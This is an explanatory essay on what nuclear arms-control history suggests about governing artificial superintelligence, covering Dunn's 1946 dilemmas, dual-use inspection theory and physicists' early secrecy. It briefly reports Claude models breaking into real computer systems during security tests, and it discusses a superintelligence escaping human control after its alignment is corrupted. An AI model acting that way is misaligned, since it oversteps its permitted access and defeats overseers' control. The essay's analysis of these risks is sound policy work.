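# Lessons from the nuclear age for governing artificial superintelligence

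## What did Frederick Dunn say about atomic power in 1946?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be an AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task. Officials and strategists considering how governments could control such a system often look for lessons in the history of nuclear weapons. For half a century after 1945, states tried to control those weapons through scientific secrecy, international ownership, threats of retaliation, treaties and inspection, and the results are on record.

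Two terms from the nuclear debate recur in the debate about AI. Deterrence means preventing an action by making the actor expect to lose more from it than they would gain. Arms control means that states agree to limit weapons, or how they develop, deploy or use them, while remaining rivals. The AI debate adds a third term, alignment, which nuclear strategists never needed because bombs have no aims. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend.

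| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin |
| July 1945 | The United States explodes the first atomic bomb, near Alamogordo, New Mexico |
| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| November 1945 | The American, British and Canadian leaders call for international control |
| March 1946 | A State Department committee proposes an international authority over atomic energy |
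| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| November 1952 | The United States tests the first full-scale hydrogen bomb |
| July 1957 | The International Atomic Energy Agency begins its existence |
| October 1962 | The Cuban missile crisis |
| August 1963 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agree to stop all tests except those underground |
| July 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature |
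| May 1972 | The United States and the Soviet Union sign their first limits on missiles and missile defences |
| December 1987 | The same two states agree to scrap their intermediate-range land-based missiles |
| July 1991 | They sign START I, which cuts long-range nuclear forces |
| December 1991 | The Soviet Union dissolves |

Agreement on nuclear weapons came slowly. *The CTBT and Beyond* (2023), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, traces the political pressure behind the 1963 test ban to a fallout accident at the American test site in the Pacific in 1954. Agreement to eliminate a whole category of missile came only in 1987, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *The Nuclear Age*. Frederick Dunn, an American scholar of international relations, wrote before any of these agreements existed. His essay appeared a month before the State Department's *A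 Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), the first detailed American plan.

### The Absolute Weapon

Dunn practised international law at the State Department before he taught it. From 1940 he directed the Yale Institute of International Studies, whose members held a realist view of politics. They expected states to act on power and interest, and doubted schemes that assumed otherwise. His introduction, "The Common Problem", opens *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), a short book of essays by five of the institute's scholars. Bernard Brodie, the editor, wrote the two chapters on war and military policy. Arnold Wolfers wrote on Soviet-American relations, Percy Corbett on international organisation, and William Fox on the control of atomic weapons.

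Brodie was a 35-year-old naval theorist when the bomb fell on Hiroshima. Within days he dropped his work on sea power and started on *The Absolute Weapon*, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* (2013). TIME's reviewer, writing in the week of publication, judged it the best overall work yet on the political implications of the bomb, but found the title "rather silly" because its contributors argued that strategists could fit the weapon into their plans like any other. Michael Krepon, a longtime analyst of arms control, called the book required reading in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well Read Wonk* (2012) and credited Brodie and his colleagues with originating the strategy of deterrence.

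The quotations from Dunn below come from a preliminary draft that circulates online. It is dated 15 February 1946 and marked for restricted distribution and "Not for quotation". One copy has a note asking the reader to return it to General Dwight Eisenhower, then the US Army's chief of staff. The printed book may differ slightly from the draft. For example, Brodie asks in the draft whether people can "transpose" an immediate crisis into a long-term problem, but Krepon quotes the book as saying "transmute".

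### A political problem

Dunn began by observing that the atomic scientists had compressed perhaps several decades of work into a very short time, then doubted whether humanity had gained by it. Some had hoped all along that their research would prove the goal impossible. Dunn wrote that atomic energy, like all physical forces, was "morally indifferent and could just as easily serve evil purposes as good". He warned that unless someone found a means of "separating out and controlling its powers of annihilation", the scientists' greatest victory might become the heaviest blow humanity had ever suffered.

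Dunn called atomic energy "morally indifferent" one sentence after judging that its capacity for mass destruction far exceeded any benefit to comfort and welfare that people could expect soon. In that context, the phrase is gloomier than it sounds on its own. The outcome would depend on who controlled atomic energy and under what rules, which no further discovery in physics could settle.

Dunn did not think the problem of atomic power should be left to the physicists or the military, the two professions then most vocal about it. He praised the physicists for raising the alarm, and thought it natural, if mistaken, that they looked for a mechanical answer like those they knew from the laboratory. The generals and admirals worried instead about the bomb's efficiency. Even the strongest state could no longer be sure of saving its cities, and a weak state that acquired the bomb might upset its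 relationship with the strong. A great power might still win a war by building up to the limit of its strength, but Dunn asked what good that was if its urban population had died in the meantime. Some officers had therefore begun to consider international limits.

Dunn thought neither group had the task of finding a means of control. That task fell to students of politics, most of whom, he admitted, had gone quiet after a few fanciful early ideas. He expected no simple formula, only patient work on "a whole mosaic of related problems". He then named the three he thought hardest.

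### Three dilemmas

Dunn's first dilemma concerns consent. No authority above states can impose control, so control must rest on voluntary agreement. But a state that can make bombs is very unlikely to give up that power merely because others promise to do the same, since a state that secretly broke its promise could then dictate to those that had kept theirs. Wide compliance with most treaties makes each party safer, but Dunn thought that every additional state that kept this one would increase "the reward to the transgressor".

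The second is about time. No state could fend off an atomic attack on its own, which pushed governments towards international action, but international action is slow. Before aircraft, there was a fairly long interval between when an aggressor's intentions became plain and when he could strike with full force. Bombers had shortened that interval, and Dunn expected atomic weapons to cut it almost to zero. A country that had to wait for an international agency to decide on countermeasures would have very little chance of saving its cities. Dunn was writing about bombers; the long-range missiles that followed a decade later left perhaps half an hour of warning.

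Dunn's third dilemma is that abolishing atomic weapons, which looks like a way out of the first two, would make the first one worse. The American, British and Canadian leaders had named abolition as an aim in November 1945, and a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow endorsed it the following month. If no bombs existed, nobody could start an atomic war tomorrow, but the first state to build one in secret would hold a complete monopoly, with what Dunn called "breath-taking" opportunities for world dominance. The temptation to cheat would grow as the world approached zero bombs, and the security of a bombless world would be "a fleeting one".

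Strategists kept returning to this argument. Herman Kahn took it up after both superpowers had built large stockpiles, when a country could cheat without building anything. In a passage that the Hudson Institute quotes, he wrote that it would be "child's play" for a nuclear power to hide hundreds of existing bombs, and that the violator would hold "an incredible advantage" if the agreement collapsed and the arms race resumed.

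The United States had an atomic monopoly when Dunn wrote and kept it until 1949, but in those years it did not come to dominate the world or even dislodge the Soviet Union from eastern Europe. This is evidence against the stronger version of Dunn's claim about how much a violator would gain. The evidence is limited, because the United States had only a handful of bombs in 1946 and had just finished a long war. A determined violator with a larger hidden stock might fare differently. The dilemma exists as long as governments believe the gain would be enormous, whether or not they are right, because that belief is enough to stop them from disarming.

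### What treaties can bear

Dunn did not rule out an effective treaty, and his reasons reflect his background as a government lawyer. He thought the public held two mistaken beliefs about treaties, often both at once: that signing one can solve any problem, and that governments break their word whenever it suits them. He answered the second by pointing out that states had been making treaties for some five thousand years, since a boundary settlement between the Mesopotamian kings of Umma and Lagash, and had properly carried out the great majority of them.

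Treaties have failed in recurring ways. Defeated countries observe a harsh peace only as long as the victors have the power and will to enforce it. Allies hesitate to enter a war in which they have no stake. Governments harmed by a change in circumstances sometimes refuse to be bound, since there is no disinterested body to revise the terms. Many other disputes arise in good faith, because treaties are written in ordinary language, which has "twilight zones" of meaning. When a new case arises, two statesmen can each sincerely believe that the text favours his own country.

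Dunn thought limits on armaments had not been a brilliant success but had not always failed either. Recent critics of the Washington naval treaty of 1922 had complained that its parties observed it too well. He thought the ingenuity of a disarmament scheme mattered less than whether it fitted the balance among the great powers at the time. He had held a version of this view since at least 1937, when he wrote, in a passage quoted in Zellen's *Bernard Brodie and the Bomb*, that a state will tenaciously resist any change that shifts the ratio of power against it, however just the claim.

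Dunn thought an atomic agreement would be among the treaties under the heaviest strain, because it would directly affect each state's security and greatly reward cheating. It would need safeguards, by which he meant any assurance against violation beyond the bare promise. (Inspectors now use the word more narrowly, for the accounting and inspection of nuclear material.) He reviewed the safeguards used in the past, such as the hostages of the Greeks, medieval oaths backed by excommunication, the occupation of territory and the pledging of revenues. As late as 1748, two English lords went to France under the Treaty of Aix-la-Chapelle as security for the return of Cape Breton Island. Of the familiar safeguards, he thought only inspection offered any promise for atomic energy.

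Yet inspection on its own would have to be "practically infallible", because a flawed system would give honest states a false sense of security. It would also leave them suspicious of one another, and a suspicious state might start building bombs in secret as a precaution.

Dunn used no mathematics, but a simple calculation shows why his standard was so high. Suppose a violator gains *G* if it escapes detection and loses *L* if inspectors catch it. It can expect to lose by cheating only if the chance of detection exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* is ten times *L*, inspectors must catch about 91 per cent of violations; if *G* is a hundred times *L*, they must catch 99 per cent. By Dunn's first and third dilemmas, *G* grows as the treaty succeeds, with more states complying and fewer bombs remaining, so the required chance of detection rises towards 100 per cent.

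Dunn admitted that his evidence on whether inspectors could reach that standard was weak. The best precedent he could find was the international control of narcotics, where inspection had exposed a number of violations but had almost no effect on those that national authorities condoned. He also argued that global control was technically possible because it could be built out of national systems, and nobody doubted that each state could police fissionable material within its own borders. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a national system works when the government wants it to, and the violator that everyone fears is a government. Dunn half conceded this when he called the matter "a political rather than a scientific problem".

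### Taking away the prize

If inspection could not be made good enough, Dunn argued, the task was to minimize what a successful violator could gain, rather than to get rid of bombs. He thought the bomb itself was the means to do this. As long as any bombs existed, the states that held them would stand ready to retaliate at once and on the fullest scale. A violator who attacked would lose his cities, transport and industry, and even in victory he would have conquered "nothing but a blackened ruin".

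This is deterrence in nearly its modern form, and it stayed in the published version as the thesis of the whole book. TIME quoted the book as calling the threat of retaliation "probably the strongest single means of determent", and reported its argument that a world where only one nation had bombs would be more dreadful than an arms race. Retaliation also eases the second dilemma, since a state that strikes back on its own authority does not have to wait for a committee.

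Dunn called the threat of atomic retaliation "powerful medicine", but he wanted it combined with inspection and diplomacy. Inspection would no longer need to be perfect, but it would still be extremely helpful. Conciliatory diplomacy would always be the first line of defence, because it could ease tensions before any government felt tempted to settle them by force. He concluded that the best way to avoid atomic war was to get rid of war itself and that, paradoxically, the greatest help in doing so was the capacity to wage atomic war at a moment's notice.

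Dunn escaped the third dilemma by giving up abolition, since states must keep bombs ready if they are to retaliate at a moment's notice. He also left some problems open. A threat to punish attack deters the use of a secret bomb far more clearly than it deters the making of one, and a state might use a hidden arsenal to intimidate others without ever firing it. States without bombs would depend on other states' willingness to retaliate for them. The whole answer also depends on the victim's weapons surviving the first blow, a condition that Brodie took up in his own chapters.

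### The passage and superintelligence

Nearly eighty years later, the defence analyst Iskander Rehman quoted Dunn's remark about moral indifference and the powers of annihilation in an essay on how advanced AI might affect nuclear deterrence. On 11 November 2025, West Point's Modern War Institute published the essay, *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* (Rehman, 2025), which he researched at the RAND Corporation. His quotation has "can be found" where Dunn's draft has "could be found". Rehman defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in every cognitive field. He compares it to atomic power because both offer extraordinary scientific and social progress, carry existential risk, and challenge settled ideas of power and control.

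He does not claim that the parallel is exact. The Modern War Institute essay gives several reasons for care:

- American and British aircraft with paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test within weeks, whereas no comparable instrument is likely to register the arrival of a first superintelligence.
- Hiroshima showed the world what the bomb could do in an instant, while a general-purpose technology such as electricity can take decades to spread through an economy.
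- Governments built the bomb in isolation; private companies lead in AI, and some of them publish their models.

Alignment is the difference most relevant to Dunn's sentence. Rehman argues that nuclear security is ultimately about controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. AI safety also means controlling a system that might "outfox its creators". Even the doomsday machine imagined during the Cold War was "a rudimentary object" with no will of its own. "Morally indifferent" describes uranium, but it describes a superintelligence only if the system does what its holders intend. If alignment fails, the system may pursue ends that none of them chose.

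Rehman uses Dunn's diagnosis but does not discuss his dilemmas, which may be more useful. The first and third arise whenever a state could gain a large advantage by secretly breaking an agreement, and many strategists expect superintelligence to provide such an advantage. Dunn's remedy is harder to apply to superintelligence because it assumes that the victim can still strike back after the violation. Rehman allows that a superintelligence might disable an enemy's command systems and overwhelm its defences, in which case the violator could keep its advantage.

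## Is superintelligence dual-use in the way atomic energy was?

A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses, or if people can do both good and harm with it. Atomic energy fits that description and superintelligence would too, but so do lorries and cargo ships. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, and that every modern arms control agreement has limited something with a civilian use. We therefore learn little about whether states could control superintelligence by calling it dual-use. Dunn's comparison holds only if the two technologies are alike on narrower points: whether anyone can separate the destructive power from the useful power, whether the technology is indifferent to how people use it, how soon the benefits arrive, and whether everyone can see the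 danger.

### The line that fissile material drew

Dunn hoped for a way to separate out atomic energy's destructive power, and physics makes this partly possible. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without fissile material, meaning enriched uranium or plutonium. Both take large and costly plants to produce, and inspectors can weigh and sample them. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need about 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs typically use about 90 per cent, so inspectors can tell from a sample whether uranium is enriched to reactor or weapons level.

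The line between civilian and military use is imperfect because the same plant can serve both. By the time a plant has enriched uranium to reactor grade, it has done well over half the work of reaching bomb grade. Reactors also make plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can extract from their spent fuel for a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe quote a 1955 US State Department paper by Gerard Smith, who foresaw many countries producing "large quantities of fissionable material equally useful for peaceful or military purposes". By 1968 the department had concluded that the countries with the most developed peaceful programmes would be nearest to a bomb.

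Nuclear non-proliferation also took great effort. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that it required an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They think it was somewhat enforceable only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

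No part of a trained AI model corresponds to bomb-grade material. The model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers, and the weights that help a chemist design a drug can also help someone design a poison. Developers try to separate safe uses from dangerous ones by training models to refuse dangerous requests. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that participants at a Washington roundtable in February 2026 thought a wider range of people could misuse AI than could misuse fissile material, even with safeguards in place.

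Separating peaceful from military uses would be even harder with superintelligence, because much of its value would lie in discovering things. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons, and physicists probably could not have reached the peaceful applications without coming close to the weapons. The nearest physical counterpart to fissile material may be the advanced chips that train and run AI models, since inspectors can at least count them.

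### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe offer a more exact way to compare the two technologies, using two scales called distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the military and civilian versions develop along separate paths, how states deploy them, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which depends on its range of uses and the cost of each additional unit.

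Each scale creates its own problem for a treaty. If outsiders cannot tell a weapon from its civilian version, they have to look closely to detect cheating. If the technology is widely used, a close look also reveals unrelated information, such as trade secrets or weaknesses in other weapons. States can often cope with one of these problems, but when they face both, any inspection good enough to catch a violation is likely to reveal information worth more to them than the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

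| | Easy to tell military from civilian | Hard to tell military from civilian |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Few obstacles to a treaty: long-range missiles since 1970 | Close inspection necessary but tolerable: nuclear technology |
| **Many uses** | Inspection risky but seldom necessary: warships, aircraft | Dead zone: cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 and, by their forecast, AI |

They tested the theory on 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 episodes. By their coding, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it. This is a good result, but the same two people devised the scales and assigned the grades, and only five episodes fall in the dead zone.

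Nuclear technology is low on both scales. Outsiders struggle to tell a peaceful programme from a military one, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 needed inspectors inside the plants. States could accept this because nuclear plants are separate from other industry and the rest of the military, and an inspector who sees an entire power station learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but only against their nuclear industry, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

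AI is low on distinguishability and high on integration. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to look like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the code, so inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings. But armed forces and companies are building AI into much of what they do, so a government would fear that what inspectors learned from one system would expose many others. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts at control face "insurmountable challenges".

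Attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons show how a treaty can fail when peaceful and military technology are hard to tell apart. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviet side repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle in the ban. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might in principle settle such questions but would reveal too much about American satellites. All three attempts failed, even though the same two governments agreed on elaborate missile inspections during this period.

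The conclusion about AI is less certain than the one about satellites. AI is not among the 24 technologies because Vaynman and Volpe left out those that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. Their reason was that states would gain little from jointly limiting electricity, so the absence of a treaty does not prove that inspection was the obstacle. But mutual restraint on superintelligence could bring enormous gains, and governments that refused to open their satellites to inspectors might accept more disclosure to avoid a catastrophe.

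Military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. Over the following years the military moved its missiles into hardened underground silos to help them survive an attack, while the space agencies kept launching large liquid-fuelled rockets from open pads. This separation allowed American negotiators to drop their demand for inspections before the two states agreed their first missile limits in 1972, though nobody had made the changes for the sake of arms control.

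In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments deliberately make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, as happened by accident with rockets. States would require military AI to run on separate hardware and isolated networks, or to carry markers that civilian systems lack. This could work for a missile with AI in its guidance system. It would help much less with superintelligence, because a single system in a commercial data centre might do both medical and weapons research. A treaty on superintelligence would probably have to limit how capable any system becomes, whoever owns it. Inspectors would then have to distinguish permitted from forbidden levels of capability, rather than military from civilian systems.

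*Dual Use Deception* also suggests regulating what states do with AI rather than what they possess. It accepts that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for most cyberattacks, but it is a poor approach if a single violation could give the violator a permanent advantage, the possibility that worried Dunn.

### Is AI morally indifferent?

Rehman points out that the nuclear age had no alignment problem. Dunn's phrase fits a superintelligence only while the system stays aligned, and Rehman adds that war could undo even a successful alignment. Armies already use decoys and false signals to deceive one another's sensors. If they did the same to a superintelligence, large amounts of corrupted data might damage whatever kept the system aligned, and an attack meant to confuse it could instead free it from human control.

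In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the view of AI behind this worry. They class AI with electricity and the internet, and criticise both optimists and pessimists for treating it as "akin to a separate species". They mean "normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. If they are right, Dunn's sentence applies to AI unchanged, and the task is still to control the people who use the technology. One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that the effects may be gradual at first but calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs.

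The description is the easiest of the three claims to check. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic judged that its Claude models had behaved in a misaligned way when they broke into real computer systems during security tests. Bomb designers never had to investigate this kind of failure. But the models were reckless in carrying out an assigned task, which is far from having purposes of their own, so the incidents do not settle how a superintelligence would behave.

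Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* takes a position between the two camps. Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not any system escapes control. People who find a rogue machine implausible may therefore dismiss the risk too quickly. On this view, solving alignment would make superintelligence as morally indifferent as Dunn considered the atom, since a perfectly obedient system would serve evil purposes as easily as good ones. Nielsen also suspects that much alignment work brings catastrophic capabilities closer. If he is right, governments would need to control the holders of superintelligence even after engineers had learned to control the system, and the nuclear record is at least relevant to controlling those holders.

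### Benefits that have already arrived

When Dunn wrote in 1946, the benefits of atomic energy were still mostly hopes. The New Republic's editorial *Nuclear Energy Post-Hiroshima* (1945) mentions President Truman's wish that constructive uses might one day counterbalance the destructive ones. The first nuclear power station to supply a public grid, at Obninsk in the Soviet Union, opened only in 1954, a year after the United States proposed spreading civilian nuclear technology through its Atoms for Peace programme. A government that gave up atomic energy in 1946 would have taken away almost nothing its citizens already used.

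With AI, the benefits have come first, and they are already substantial. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, a Google DeepMind model predicted storm paths more accurately than the leading conventional models. Better predictions help officials decide which towns to evacuate. In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent built on a general language model, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database engine that runs on most smartphones. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before the faulty code reached an official release. The same ability to find flaws would have been just as useful to an attacker, so nobody could have removed the danger without also losing the repair.

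Restraint therefore means giving up more than it did in 1946, and more people would resist it. More money is also at stake. The Federation of American Scientists put the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, at under $50 billion, compared with more than $400 billion of current investment in AI data centres.

How much benefit would be lost depends on where a limit would fall. A ban on superintelligence could leave the hurricane model alone, because it is a specialised system. Most of the benefits lost to such a ban would be future ones, such as undiscovered cures, and in that respect the choice resembles the one in Dunn's day. The models that find software flaws are a harder case because they are general systems. The training that makes them better at useful work may also lead towards superintelligence, so a limit would slow both.

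### A single shock or a slow spread

Hiroshima showed everyone within days what the new weapon could do. A table in Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* lists several technologies with their military effects and the agreements that followed. It pairs the mass effects of chemical weapons with the Geneva Protocol and the later Chemical Weapons Convention, and those of nuclear weapons with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The table suggests that states often limit a weapon after seeing it used, although the Outer Space Treaty, also listed, banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had used one there.

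AI may never provide such a moment. Rehman's point about the slow spread of electricity comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has studied general-purpose technologies. These technologies spread slowly because people first have to invent things to go with them and reorganise their work. In Ding's account, how widely a country can adopt such a technology often matters more than being the first to invent it. Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the process into the invention of a method, the making of products, early adoption and a long period of adaptation. He sees a big gap between AI models and useful products.

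The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will diffuse slowly, and the hurricane forecasts are some evidence for its position. The US National Hurricane Center began working with Google DeepMind in June 2025, and its forecasters were already consulting the company's model during that year's hurricane season, which is quick for a public agency with lives at stake. However, forecasting is an unusually easy case because forecasters learn within days which model was right about each storm.

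Even if Ding is correct about economies, his account may not cover the case that worries strategists most. A state or company that used a superintelligence to plan cyberattacks or design weapons would not need to wait for hospitals and factories to adopt it. Capability could leap suddenly and secretly inside one laboratory while daily life changed slowly. Other governments would have no shock to alarm them and little time to respond. In her chapter of the volume she wrote with colleagues, Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before the technology arrives, because states will misjudge one another's progress.

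A visible shock can put a danger on the agenda, but governments still have to want the same remedy. In 1946, the year after Hiroshima, they failed to agree on international control. Three years later, according to Rehman, some senior American officials refused to believe that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, even though aircraft had collected the radioactive debris.

### What an imperfect analogy can teach

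Faced with such differences, many critics conclude that nuclear history has little to offer. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, examined the literature to see whether that follows. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then followed up their references. She kept those that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations. This left 43, which she sorted into four problem areas:

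- The early development of a transformative technology, including scientists' attempts at secrecy and the first plans for international control.
- International security and strategy, including deterrence and technology races.
- International institutions and agreements, where the International Atomic Energy Agency is the most popular model and also a frequent target.
- Domestic safety regulation, where researchers borrow from reactor licensing, liability law and the reporting of accidents.

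The differences that critics stress appear in all four. AI is a general-purpose technology that changes faster than institutions can respond, and its software is harder to monitor than nuclear material. Private companies lead its development, whereas states controlled nuclear research from early on. Governments also disagree about the risks of AI in a way they did not about the bomb after Hiroshima.

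Hatz accepts these differences but argues that they count mainly against copying nuclear institutions. The analogy can also be a source of concepts. For example, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, and ask whether the threat of sabotage could produce a similar stand-off over AI projects. In a 2022 model that Hatz discusses, Stafford and colleagues combined the logic of nuclear rivalry with that of a patent race. They found that spending on safety can sometimes increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. The borrowed concept was useful there because it helped produce a result that could apply to AI and not to bombs.

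The analogy can also provide warnings, and differences between the two technologies may be as useful for this as similarities. A nuclear policy that worked only because uranium is rare and easy to measure will probably fail for software, and it is better to learn this from history than by trying it. Finally, nuclear history widens the range of options that people take seriously. In 1946, American officials proposed an international authority that would own the dangerous parts of atomic energy, and this precedent makes it easier to discuss an equally drastic plan for AI.

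This convincingly answers anyone who rejects the comparison outright, but Hatz chose works that already used nuclear history to make recommendations, so her sample cannot show how often doing so misleads. A bold proposal may also be a bad one, and the 1946 plan failed. The February 2026 roundtable reached a judgement similar to hers, which the Federation of American Scientists summarised by calling the analogy "informative and incomplete".

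The analogy would have another weakness even if AI closely resembled atomic energy. There has been only one nuclear age, so historians cannot observe how it would have gone without the treaties or without the Cuban missile crisis. Hatz credits this point to Toby Ord, who notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and to Zaidi and Dafoe, who add that the surviving records may be biased.

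No state has used a nuclear weapon in war for about eighty years, but this is weak evidence that deterrence or the treaties worked as their designers intended. If the chance of nuclear war was a constant *p* each year, independent of what happened in other years, the chance of eighty years without one was (1 − *p*)^80. That is about 92 per cent for a very safe system with *p* at 0.1 per cent, and about 45 per cent for a dangerous one with *p* at 1 per cent. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the safe system as under the dangerous one. Better evidence comes from what each government knew, what it feared the other side would do, and why it accepted one set of inspectors and turned another away.

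## What did scientists' warnings and secrecy achieve?

Before any government had a nuclear programme, a few physicists tried to control the bomb by restricting who could read about it. Their leader was Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian who had fled Nazi persecution for England. In 1933 he realised that if a neutron striking a nucleus released two more neutrons, and each of those did the same, the reaction would double at every step. After eighty doublings, it would reach as many atoms as half a kilogram of uranium contains.

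Szilárd patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and later gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. The historian Spencer Weart, using private papers and interviews, found in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable. They were right about the mechanisms Szilárd then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for money.

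### The French refusal

News of fission reached Szilárd in New York in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down an unlikely result and Szilárd by preparing for the worst. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes the same misunderstanding in AI, where developers think it conservative to assume that progress will not be faster than expected, and safety researchers think it conservative to assume that it will.

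A chain reaction needs each fission to release more than one neutron, so the number released was the most important fact to hide. By mid-March the Columbia physicists and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had each found that fission releases some neutrons. Szilárd and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, wanted to hold the Columbia papers back. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's decision. Szilárd's friends then cabled colleagues in France and Britain to propose that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who made a discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support.

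Joliot refused. His team replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because an American news service had already reported neutrons from uranium. The report concerned a harmless side effect, but the French did not know that. They also had little reason to believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, which seemed to come from two refugees with no authority. Szilárd's February letter had promised a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy, but none came for weeks. Meanwhile, Fermi had written to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. If they waited while others published, the French might lose the funds they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb.

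On 22 April 1939, *Nature* printed their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and German scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office in Berlin. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

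One refusal was enough to defeat the plan. If ten laboratories each independently have a 90 per cent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all ten keep it is about 35 per cent. Ord connects this with the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic person decides for everybody because anyone can act alone. He recommends deciding by vote, as Fermi agreed to do. OpenAI ran into the same problem in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Within months, two computer science graduates had trained and published their own copy.

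### What the physicists withheld

Secrecy succeeded a year later, after war had changed many minds. Szilárd held back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis. Despite Fermi's angry objections, George Pegram of Columbia asked him not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that ordinary graphite could be used in a reactor. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilárd a paper that in effect explained how to make plutonium, and agreed to delay publishing it.

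Two Berkeley physicists published the first step of that recipe in June because they had not seen its connection with fission. The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send him sensitive papers before printing them. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official history, describes the arrangement as purely voluntary and very successful.

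Keeping the carbon measurement secret may have mattered most. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Ord reports that Soviet physicists did publish accurate figures for graphite in a prominent journal, and the Germans appear not to have noticed.

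While Szilárd was urging his colleagues to keep silent, he was also warning the government. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein prepared the letter that told President Roosevelt a bomb might be possible. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which received its first funds, $6,000, in February 1940. By November 1941 officials had approved about $300,000 for uranium research, while the budget of a single radar laboratory was several million. Most of the urgency came from Britain, where a government committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible. The head of the American committee filed the British report away without showing it to his scientists, and there it stayed until the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over to find out why nobody had replied. By Ord's figures, the United States spent $15 million in the three years after the letter and more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

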